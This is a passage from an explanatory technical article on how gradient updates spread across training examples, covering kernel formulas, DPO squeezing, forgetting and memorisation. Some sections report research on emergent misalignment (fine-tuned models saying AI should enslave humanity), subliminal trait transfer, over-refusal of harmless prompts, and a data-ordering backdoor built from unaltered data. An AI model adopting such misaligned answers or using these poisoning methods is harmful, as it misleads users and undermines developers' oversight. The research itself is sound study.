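**The kernel, K,** is now a table. Each entry is the dot product of the gradient of one token's score at o and the gradient of one token's score at u. The table determines how strongly an update on u changes the scores at o, and which tokens' scores change.

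**The normalisation, A,** turns changes in scores into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average change in score, weighted by the model's current probabilities at o.

If u is the earlier prediction of "Paris", the slopes are −0.75 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon". With all the remaining probability on a third token, the gap is (−0.75, 0.1, 0.65). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a kernel that passes each push on at full strength to the same token, the scores at o change by +0.075, −0.01 and −0.065. If the probabilities at o are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 0.0215. The log probability of "Paris" therefore rises by 0.075 − 0.0215 = 0.0535. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 at o, the same push raises its log probability by only 0.001.

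For an answer of several tokens, the effects at each position add up.

Ren first demonstrates the formula on images of handwritten digits. After one step on an image of a 4, the network gave the label "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. Over longer training, the kernel's size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable. The gap changes much faster. In a separate test with artificial data, the network's prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the correct class, because similar examples with correct labels pushed it there. Once the network had learned those examples, their gaps shrank, and the prediction turned towards the wrong label.

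Fine-tuning strengthens a kind of hallucination in which a language model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Ren and Sutherland use the framework to offer an explanation, which they call hypothetical. If the kernel between the two questions is large, raising the probability of an answer to B also raises its probability as a reply to A.

### The squeezing effect

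Preference training also lowers the probability of some answers. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01. Each row below shows them after one step of size 1, applied directly to the scores:

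| Token pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Fourth | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| First | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the fourth token lowers its probability by less than 0.01, yet the first token gains 0.10, nearly all of it from the second and third. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If people preferred the second token as the answer, the update would have made it less likely without pushing it down directly. Pushing down the first token does not have this effect, and makes the second more likely.

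The rejected answers in DPO often come from a fixed dataset rather than from the model being trained, which is called off-policy training. The model may already give these answers a very low probability, as in the second row. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the chosen answers less likely, the pattern Lambert describes. Answers the model has just generated tend to have a higher probability, which helps explain why training on them works better.

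The DPO loss weakens its own updates as training proceeds, because its slope shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that this weakening is too slight for answers that are unlikely but not yet extremely so. Their method gives a rejected answer less weight the lower its probability under the model. They tested it on a 72-billion-weight model that handles images and text. On the MMMU benchmark, the model scored 71.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 71.1 after ordinary DPO and 74.6 with the new method, which also changes the supervised stage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to directions of high curvature, along which downward pushes make the model's errors grow quickly. It proposes an optimiser that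 favours flatter regions.

### Measuring the kernel in a language model

The arithmetic in the table needed only the softmax function. Answering most questions about spillover also requires measuring the kernel in the model being studied.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a real version of the rare-word problem in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How to kill a python process". The team fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but all three models refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10 per cent during the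 early and middle parts of training.

Lu and colleagues then estimated the kernel for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each type. The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high throughout training. Given that measurement, the formula explains why refusals spread to the look-alikes, but it could not have predicted that the model would treat a question about software as close to a question about violence. They measured the overall size of the kernel table, which has no sign, so the result shows how strongly two prompts are linked but not which answer the link favours.

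The team got better evidence by trying to change the kernel. Before safety training, they added a stage to push apart the model's internal representations of the two types of prompt, which should lower the kernel between them. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of their resistance to harmful ones.

### Learning one task and losing another

The same formula describes forgetting, where training on a new task makes old answers less likely. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, extended it to models that developers keep updating. They write g for the gap with its sign reversed, so that it points towards the true token, and split the kernel into the part from the output layer and the part from all earlier layers:

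$$\Delta \ln p(y_o \mid o) \approx \eta\left[(g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + (W^{\top}g_o)^{\top} J_o J_u^{\top} (W^{\top}g_u)\right]$$

Here h is the list of values entering the output layer, W is that layer's weight matrix, and J contains the derivatives of h with respect to the earlier weights. The first term is large when the two predictions push the same tokens up or down and the model represents their contexts similarly. Through the second term, different tokens can affect each other if their rows in W are similar.

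Calculating J for a large model takes a lot of computation, so the team approximates the second term with values from ordinary forward passes. They tested the approximation by searching for translations of exam questions in four other languages, where few answer tokens overlap. On one set of questions, they found the right match 48.8 per cent of the time with the first term alone and 62.5 per cent with both terms. On a set of school maths problems, adding the second term raised accuracy from 44.5 to 60 per cent.

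Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which new training damages old answers. In a collision, one or a few updates push the model strongly away from something it was confident about. The squared length of g identifies these updates because it is close to 2 when the model is nearly certain of a wrong token and about 1 when the model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens. Skipping updates with a squared length above 1.5 or 1.8 protected the models' general abilities and changed their maths scores by at most 2.6 percentage points. A threshold of 1.0 removed so many ordinary updates that the models learned the new task badly.

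In erosion, harm builds up over many updates, none of which does much alone. Solutions to maths problems often begin with words such as "To solve this", so training on them slowly lowers the probability that the model will answer a multiple-choice question with a bare letter. Skipping the large updates barely helped. When the maths training used one response format and the multiple-choice questions used another, the models kept most of their ability to follow the required format and still learned the maths.

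The kernel also changes during training. After a model had trained on about 100 million tokens of medical text, its output layer passed on weaker signals from unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the model learned those tasks more slowly. Restoring the original output layer recovered part of the lost speed. Describing a full training run therefore requires summing the changing kernel over every step, as the path kernel does.

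### Emergent misalignment

The spillovers described so far connect prompts with similar wording or format. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found a spillover between much less similar prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on code with hidden security flaws, and then asked it questions unrelated to code.

According to Nature Asia, a site run by the publisher of the 2026 journal version, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time and the original never did. Some of the misaligned answers included the claim that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and others contained harmful or violent advice.

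In one control, the training data kept the insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone cannot account for the effect. This result anticipated inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt or fine-tuning that gets a model to obey harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the affected models can still refuse such requests directly.

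Later experiments reproduced the effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared whether developers trained all the weights or only a minimal add-on to them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what determines the size of the effect. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not make models clearly better aligned when they had learned the narrow task equally well. They also trained models on real chemistry questions, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human-written answer. Both versions made the models more misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. Some of the damage therefore comes from further fine-tuning itself, perhaps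 because the model forgets parts of its earlier safety training.

The first-order formula allows effects like these. The loss covers only the code, but the answer to "I am bored" changes whenever the kernel between that prompt and the coding examples is not zero. The formula does not imply that the change will be towards hostility. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured how much the model's internal activations for training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, which is related to the kernel. Greater overlap was associated with more similar changes after fine-tuning. The activations for a test prompt alone predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores, so much of the difference between questions remains unexplained.

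Other researchers have tried to explain why the change goes in this direction. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning strengthens internal features linked to toxic personalities, which the model had learned from human text in pretraining. On this account, insecure code fits a malicious character, so training on it makes that character more probable, which changes answers on every topic. Soligo and colleagues found that a general solution, in which the model behaves badly everywhere, was easier to reach and more stable than one limited to the training topic. Both findings partly explain why the kernel might link code to hostility, but developers can't use either to calculate the effect of a new dataset before training. According to Nature Asia, how the behaviour spreads across tasks is still unclear.

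### Subliminal learning

The training examples in emergent misalignment contain something bad, but those in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) had no apparent connection to the trait the model learned. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a student model on them, and asked for its favourite animal. The student named cats more often than before, even though it had never seen the teacher's instruction.

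Cloud and colleagues observed this in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. In control experiments, shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect, so it depends on their order. Students also did not pick up the trait when they and the teacher started from different weights.

A theorem in the same paper explains why the starting weights might matter. Let teacher and student both start at θ₀, and let training on the trait move the teacher by a small amount Δ_T. The student now takes one step to bring its outputs on some inputs closer to the teacher's. If J holds the slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about JΔ_T. With a squared-error loss, the student's step is

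$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

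The two-weight model shows both outcomes. Training on A moves the teacher to (−0.5, 0), so its score for (1, 1) is −0.5. A student starts at (0, 0) and takes one step towards matching that score, with a learning rate of 0.5. This moves the student to (−0.25, −0.25) and lowers its score for A by 0.25, although it never trained on A. If the student instead imitates the teacher only on (0, 1), their scores already agree, so its weights don't change.

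The proof requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs also includes every other difference between the two models, and the student's slopes are no longer the ones that relate Δ_T to the teacher's outputs, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The proof also covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that later steps may not stay aligned, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

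A small image experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closest to the theorem's conditions. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in that task. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from 100 runs of this experiment that continued alignment between the two gradients drives the transfer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the experiment with Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, taking the noise image as u and the digit as o.

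The effect in language models turned out to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to each matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complex it can be. Before fine-tuning, 8.9 per cent of the Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. Training all the weights did not transfer the preference.

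The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves. The first two prompts tell the model it is Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
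| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

Students fine-tuned under either of the other prompts scored almost the same with the ChatGPT prompt, so much of that 19 to 20 per cent probably comes from the prompt itself. The large effects appear only when fine-tuning and testing share a prompt that names a model. Nief and colleagues also applied the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt and recovered most of the effect for two other animals. In terms of the kernel, a request for numbers and a question about animals have little in common except the text placed before them, and the transfer depends largely on that text.

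*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in three models when all the weights were trainable. Students trained with Adam reliably acquired the trait, but those trained with plain SGD did not, despite reaching a similarly low training loss. This makes the theorem a less convincing explanation, because it describes plain gradient descent on all the weights. However, the theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, not its size, and the effect may be too small to notice under those conditions.

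Researchers still disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the teacher encodes its trait in number patterns in an essentially random way that only a matching student can decode. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture, and finds that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser such as Adam is required. Its experiments used models straight from pretraining instead of chat models, and some trained the student on the teacher's full token probabilities, which carry more information than sampled numbers. These results don't contradict the theorem, which gave only a sufficient condition, but they do mean that a developer cannot rule out transfer merely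 because the teacher and student come from different model families.

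## How many updates combine into one model

The first-order formula covers one small step, but a language model goes through hundreds of thousands of them. Under plain SGD each step subtracts a scaled batch gradient, so the final weights are the initial weights minus the sum of everything the steps subtracted:

$$\theta_N = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k(\theta_{k-1})$$

Here g_k is the gradient of the loss on batch k. The program computes it at θ_{k−1}, the weights after the earlier batches, so how much an example changes the weights depends on what the model has already learned.

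The two-weight model shows this with one more training example. Example A is still the harmful request without the rare word, x = (1, 0), labelled "refuse". Example B is a harmful request that contains the rare word, x = (1, 1), labelled "comply". With a learning rate of 1, training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (−0.5, 0), as before. The model now gives B a probability of complying of only 0.378, so the loss slope is −0.622 and the next step adds 0.622 times B's input. The final weights are

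$$-0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.622\,(1, 1) \approx (0.12,\ 0.62)$$

Each example adds its input, multiplied by a number, to the sum of updates. In a deep network, the gradient of the model's output takes the place of the input.

### Domingos's theorem

The sum gives the weights, but people usually want to know about answers. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a matching sum for the model's output. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that keeps training examples and answers a query x by comparing it with them:

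$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b$$

K measures how similar the query is to example i, a_i says how much that example counts, and b is a constant. The derivation assumes a model with one output and updates that use all the training examples at once:

1. Let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows. The weights then follow a smooth curve, with dθ/dt = −Σ_i ∇ℓ_i(θ), where the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.
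2. By the chain rule, the output for a query x changes at the rate df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt.
3. The chain rule also splits each loss gradient into ∇ℓ_i = ℓ′_i ∇f(x_i), where ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. Substituting this gives the first-order formula for a whole dataset, with K_t as the tangent kernel at time t:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)$$

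4. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$$

5. Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over training, produces the form of a kernel machine:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i\,K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i), \qquad K^{\text{path}} = \int_0^T K_t\,dt, \qquad a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i K_t\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t\,dt}$$

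The trained model's answer to a query is the untrained model's answer plus one contribution from each training example. An example contributes a lot if the model got it badly wrong at points in training when the same weight changes affected the model's answers to both the example and the query.

In the two-weight model, the tangent kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and it never changes, so we can calculate the contributions directly. After training on A and then B, the score for a harmful request without the rare word is −0.5 from A plus 0.62 from B, or 0.12. For a harmless request that contains the rare word, A contributes nothing and B contributes 0.62.

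Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a "superposition of the training examples". Each example contributes its gradient, and training adds all the gradients into the same set of weights. Running the model on a query compares the query with every example at once. An ordinary kernel machine has to store its examples and compare the query with them one by one, whereas the network's size and running time do not grow with the number of examples.

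He also argues that if a network works by comparing queries with training examples, this would explain why networks sometimes reproduce whole training items and why they can fail on inputs far from their training data. He thinks it would also cast doubt on the common belief that deep learning discovers new ways to represent its data.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, a_i is fixed for each example i. In step 5, a_i is an average of the loss slope, weighted by the example's similarity to the query, so it changes from query to query, as Domingos notes. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and recommend stopping at step 4. In their view, only the model's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

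Step 5 can even fail. Suppose that for some example and query, the tangent kernel is 1 during the first unit of training time and −1 during the second. The loss slope is −0.5 during the first unit and −0.1 during the second. By step 4, the example contributes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the answer. But the path kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, so no coefficient can be multiplied by it to give 0.4.

The tangent kernel changes during training in networks with hidden units. In the six-weight network, a single step on (1, 2) with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the kernel between (1, 2) and (1, 0) from 9 to 9.37. Calculating the contributions in step 4 therefore requires the weights from every stage of training, but the finished model contains only the final weights.

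### Real steps and real optimisers

Domingos assumed that the steps are small enough for the weights to follow a smooth curve. He considered this a good approximation in practice because learning rates are small, but in training at the edge of stability, the weights bounce from side to side.

Courtois and colleagues replaced the integral in step 4 with a sum over actual steps and showed that the remaining error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. For linear regression the error disappears, because the kernel never changes. For networks the bound can be weak. One of their experiments took 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so the squares add up to 1, and the bound guarantees little unless the constant is small.

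*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the error by changing the kernel. For each step, it averages the query's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, while keeping the training examples' gradients fixed at the old weights. The average slope along the line, multiplied by the line's length, gives the exact change in the output. A model trained for N steps therefore equals the initial model plus N kernel machines, one for each step.

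Domingos's proof extends to random batches, since an example missing from a batch contributes nothing at that step. He left other variants of gradient descent open, including Adam. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the exact version to AdamW, with its momentum, weight decay and changing learning rate. Their formula has one contribution for each training example and a separate one for weight decay. They checked it on two image classifiers and a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on modular addition. When they approximated each average with 100 points along the line, the formula reproduced every classification by all three models. With only 10 points, it agreed with the transformer on 74.8 per cent of inputs.

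An exact account takes a great deal of computation and storage because it has an entry for every combination of step, weight, training example and output. A run with 350,000 steps and a model with 375 billion weights would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ entries for each pair of training example and output. Summing the entries early, or using only some of the steps, reduces the computation or storage needed but loses detail or exactness.

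Under Adam, an example's contribution also depends on other examples. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which includes gradients from other examples. The same gradient would have counted for more or less if the neighbouring batches had been different.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) keeps Domingos's smooth form and extends it to SGD, momentum, Adam and RMSprop, which rescales slopes as Adam does but has no momentum. In the formulas, momentum adds an exponentially fading contribution from past gradients, and adaptive rescaling changes the kernel so that weights with large past slopes count less.

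These formulas give the expected output, averaged over all the random batches a run might have drawn, rather than the output of the one model a developer trained. The error is proportional to the learning rate for the three simpler optimisers and to its square root for Adam. At a learning rate of 0.0001 the square root is 0.01, so Adam's bound is much looser unless its constant is far smaller. The proofs also require smooth functions, so they cover networks that use max(0, a) only within regions where no hidden unit switches on or off.

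### Matching examples or learning a rule

The theorem is often read as proof that networks only interpolate between their training examples. Courtois and colleagues looked for evidence of this by training an image network to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple procedure solves the task by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. The network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on shapes like those in its training data, but failed on a much more complicated one.

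In a one-dimensional version of the task, however, some networks did learn the rule. The team used an architecture that could carry out the correct procedure exactly and trained it on inputs with 10 crossings. Once its layers were wide enough, the network also solved inputs with 20 crossings, with an error of about one in ten million. A slight change to the architecture prevented this.

Domingos's formula holds, to the same approximation, for both the network that failed and the one that learned the rule, so it can't be used to decide between the two descriptions. Training changes the gradients from which the kernel is built, so two inputs that look nothing alike can become "similar" because the network has learned to treat them by the same rule.

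Under plain SGD, every change to the weights is a combination of training gradients, so the model can't learn anything that requires moving the weights in some other direction. In the two-weight model, for example, training on A alone can never move w₂.

### The order of the examples

Each gradient depends on the weights when it is computed, so changing the order of the batches changes the final model. If B comes before A, the weights first move to (0.5, 0.5). The model's probability of complying on A is then 0.622, and the step on A lowers w₁ by 0.622, to −0.12. If both examples are in one batch, the program computes both gradients at (0, 0), and the changes to w₁ cancel.

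| Training | Final weights | Probability of complying without the rare word | Probability of complying with the rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.12, 0.62) | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| B, then A | (−0.12, 0.50) | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| A and B in one batch | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Both probabilities in the table are for harmful requests. After training on the same two examples, the model leans towards complying with an ordinary harmful request if the examples came in one order, and towards refusing if they came in the other.

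Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, separate the part of the sum that depends on order by expanding it around the initial weights:

$$\theta_N \approx \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{j} g_j(\theta_0) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j(\theta_0)\,g_k(\theta_0)$$

H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch j, which measures how that batch's gradient changes when the weights move. The single sum doesn't depend on the order of the batches. The double sum has one term for each pair of batches. The earlier batch k moves the weights by −ηg_k, which changes the gradient that the later batch j produces. Swapping the two batches replaces H_j g_k with H_k g_j, which is usually a different vector.

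For A followed by B, every entry of H_B at the starting weights is 0.25, and the gradient of A is (0.5, 0). Their product is (0.125, 0.125). Adding this correction to the plain total of (0, 0.5) gives predicted weights of (0.125, 0.625). For B followed by A, the correction is (−0.125, 0), so the predicted weights are (−0.125, 0.5). Both predictions are within 0.003 of the true weights.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the plain total would be 10 times smaller and the correction 100 times smaller. Order can still matter in a long run with small steps, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, reaching about 61 billion in a run of 350,000 steps. In a random order, many of the differences between one order and another tend to cancel. The expansion leaves out terms for groups of three or more batches, so it is accurate only while the weights stay fairly close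 to where they started.

### Different data, the same weights

Putting A and B in one batch moved the weights to (0, 0.5). A fresh model reaches the same weights after one step on a single, different example, a harmless request that contains the rare word, x = (0, 1), labelled "comply". The probability starts at 0.5 and the slope is −0.5, so the weights become (0, 0.5).

Different datasets can produce the same sum of updates, so someone who has only the finished model cannot tell whether it was trained on two harmful requests with opposite labels or on one harmless request. Testing the model's behaviour cannot settle the question either, because the weights determine every output.

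The two gradients in this example cancel by design, but a counting argument shows that the same must happen in large models. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the finished model has room for about one bit per training token, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits. There are therefore vastly more possible training sequences of that length than possible settings of the weights, so many different sequences must lead to identical models, given the same starting point and procedure.

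The argument does not identify those sequences, most of which would be gibberish. It rules out a general method for recovering the training data from the weights alone, but a model may still be able to repeat particular passages word for word.

### A backdoor from unaltered data

Two groups of examples can have much the same effect on a model if their gradients are similar. A large dataset may contain ordinary examples whose combined gradient is close to that of a very different group. An attacker who controls how the training program receives its data could then choose which genuine examples appear together, and when, so that the updates resemble those from a poisoned dataset. Shumailov and colleagues tested this idea in 2021.

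For comparison, they built a backdoor in the usual way, by altering training images, in a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The classifier responded to the trigger 99 per cent of the time. With unaltered images and labels, it responded 91 per cent of the time (± 13) when the attacker could see the model during training, and 68 per cent (± 19) when the attacker had to rely on a separate model trained alongside it. These last two results varied a lot between runs.

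The team also measured how much order alone could damage a model. On the same kind of image task, putting the same batches in an unfavourable order lowered test accuracy from 90.5 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent. Regrouping the examples into different batches lowered it to between 26 and 31 per cent. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, changing only the order of batches made almost no difference.

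The experiment shows that inspecting every example and finding nothing wrong is not enough to rule out a backdoor, because the sum of the updates also depends on how the examples were grouped and ordered. But it used small classifiers, and the attacker had far more control than someone who can only place text on the web, so it does not show that anyone could do the same to a large language model.

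### Forgetting during training

A later update can undo an earlier one even when the two concern different subjects. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes a case in which this happens because a token is missing from the new data. The token is never the correct prediction, so training only pushes its score down. *A Deafening Silence* points out that even tiny pushes matter under Adam if they keep the same direction.

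With the usual ε of 0.00000001, a weight with a steady slope of 0.000001 still moves by 99 per cent of the learning rate at each step. Fine-tuning a model on English text could therefore keep lowering the scores of tokens used only in another language, even though no training example is intended to lower them.

Weight decay erodes earlier updates too. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write the final weights under AdamW as

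$$\theta_T = c_0\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\eta_t\,u_t, \qquad c_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

where u_t is Adam's rescaled gradient at step t and c_t is the share of that update which survives the decay in all later steps. At the peak settings of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, an update keeps only 7 per cent of its direct contribution after 100,000 steps. Once the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the decay slows by the same factor. Updates near the end are smaller, but little happens afterwards to erase them.

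To measure forgetting, Bordt and colleagues put benchmark questions into the training text and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on questions they had held back. In one experiment, a model with 124 million weights was trained on some questions up to 144 times within a stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, it still scored higher on every group of repeated questions than on the held-back ones. After 12.5 billion tokens, it no longer scored significantly higher on any of them.

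This required new text. When the team kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage shrank for a while and then levelled off above zero.

The effect also appeared in a larger model. The team took OLMo-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion weights, partway through its training and showed it each question from four benchmarks four times. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. They then continued training it on ordinary data for 25,000 steps, 13 per cent of the remaining training, and 87 per cent of the gain disappeared.

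When an example appears in training also matters. Questions repeated mostly early in a run gave the smallest advantage, while those spread evenly through the run gave the largest, ahead of those concentrated near the end. Recency therefore explains only part of the effect, and Bordt and colleagues suggest that spacing the repetitions helps the model retain the questions.

*The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) compares how well models remember individual batches from different points in a run. Models trained with AdamW remembered later batches better, and by the end they did not remember batches from before the learning rate began to fall. The paper attributes the slower forgetting late in training to the learning-rate schedule. It proposes an optimiser that adds a second momentum term to AdamW. Models trained with it remember batches for longer, so developers have some control over how quickly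 a model forgets.

In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, stronger weight decay led to faster forgetting, and forgetting was always faster than the decay formula alone predicted. They therefore used the formula as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too large to test. By this estimate, direct contributions from the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's training had vanished by the end, as had those from the first 10 per cent for Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. The Llama figure assumes a weight decay of 0.1.

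Even if these estimates are right, the early text still affected the finished model, because it changed the weights at which the program computed every later gradient. With different early text, later examples would have produced different updates, even after the early updates' own terms in the sum had decayed to zero. The experiments covered only benchmark questions, and the team warns that random strings or unique personal details may behave differently.

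Evidence suggests that some rare passages do survive. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied the exact decomposition for AdamW to Pythia, a family of open models with saved weights from many stages of training. They studied passages that the finished model could continue word for word. An update's effect on the loss for such a passage is the product of three quantities: how sensitive the loss is to the weights, how far the update moves them, and how closely the update's direction aligns with the gradient of that loss.

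For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text began to point in a direction that weakened the model's memory of the passage after about 256 steps, and this effect grew as training went on. Each new occurrence of the passage repaired some of the damage. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, updates from other text were on average almost perpendicular to that direction, so they did little harm and the model could keep the passage without further repetition.

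The team studied only 32 passages of each kind. Pythia's developers had not saved Adam's running averages, so the team simulated single updates at the saved stages and left out momentum. The measurements therefore show which way other text was pushing the model at those moments, but do not give a complete history of how any one passage survived.

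## What the weights retain of individual examples

A trained model keeps only the aggregate effect of its data, with no list of examples, sources or dates. People can still recover some individual examples from its weights. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The two-weight model shows how a sum of training updates can reveal one of them. After training on A and then B, w₂ is 0.62, all of it from B, the only example with the rare word. Under plain SGD, a thousand further examples without that word would change w₁ many times but leave w₂ unchanged. Anyone who knew that only one training example contained the word could tell from the sign of w₂ that that example's label was "comply".

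### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A model can produce a training sentence without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training item that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that has learned to multiply could give that answer without having seen the item.

They therefore measure memorisation by compression. A model that gives a text x the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. This is the cross-entropy loss again, in base 2 and added up over the text. The team compares the trained model with a reference model, which represents the general patterns of the language:

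$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_\theta(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model holds 50 bits of information specific to that passage. Morris and colleagues call these 50 bits unintended memorisation, and they treat information that comes from general patterns as generalisation. If the trained model needs 210 bits, unintended memorisation is measured as zero.

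For ordinary text, the result depends on the reference model. This was a large model trained on much more data, including the passages in question, so anything it had memorised counts as general knowledge.

### Bits per weight

To measure a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns to generalise from. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Any model that encodes a training sequence in fewer bits must have stored something about it.

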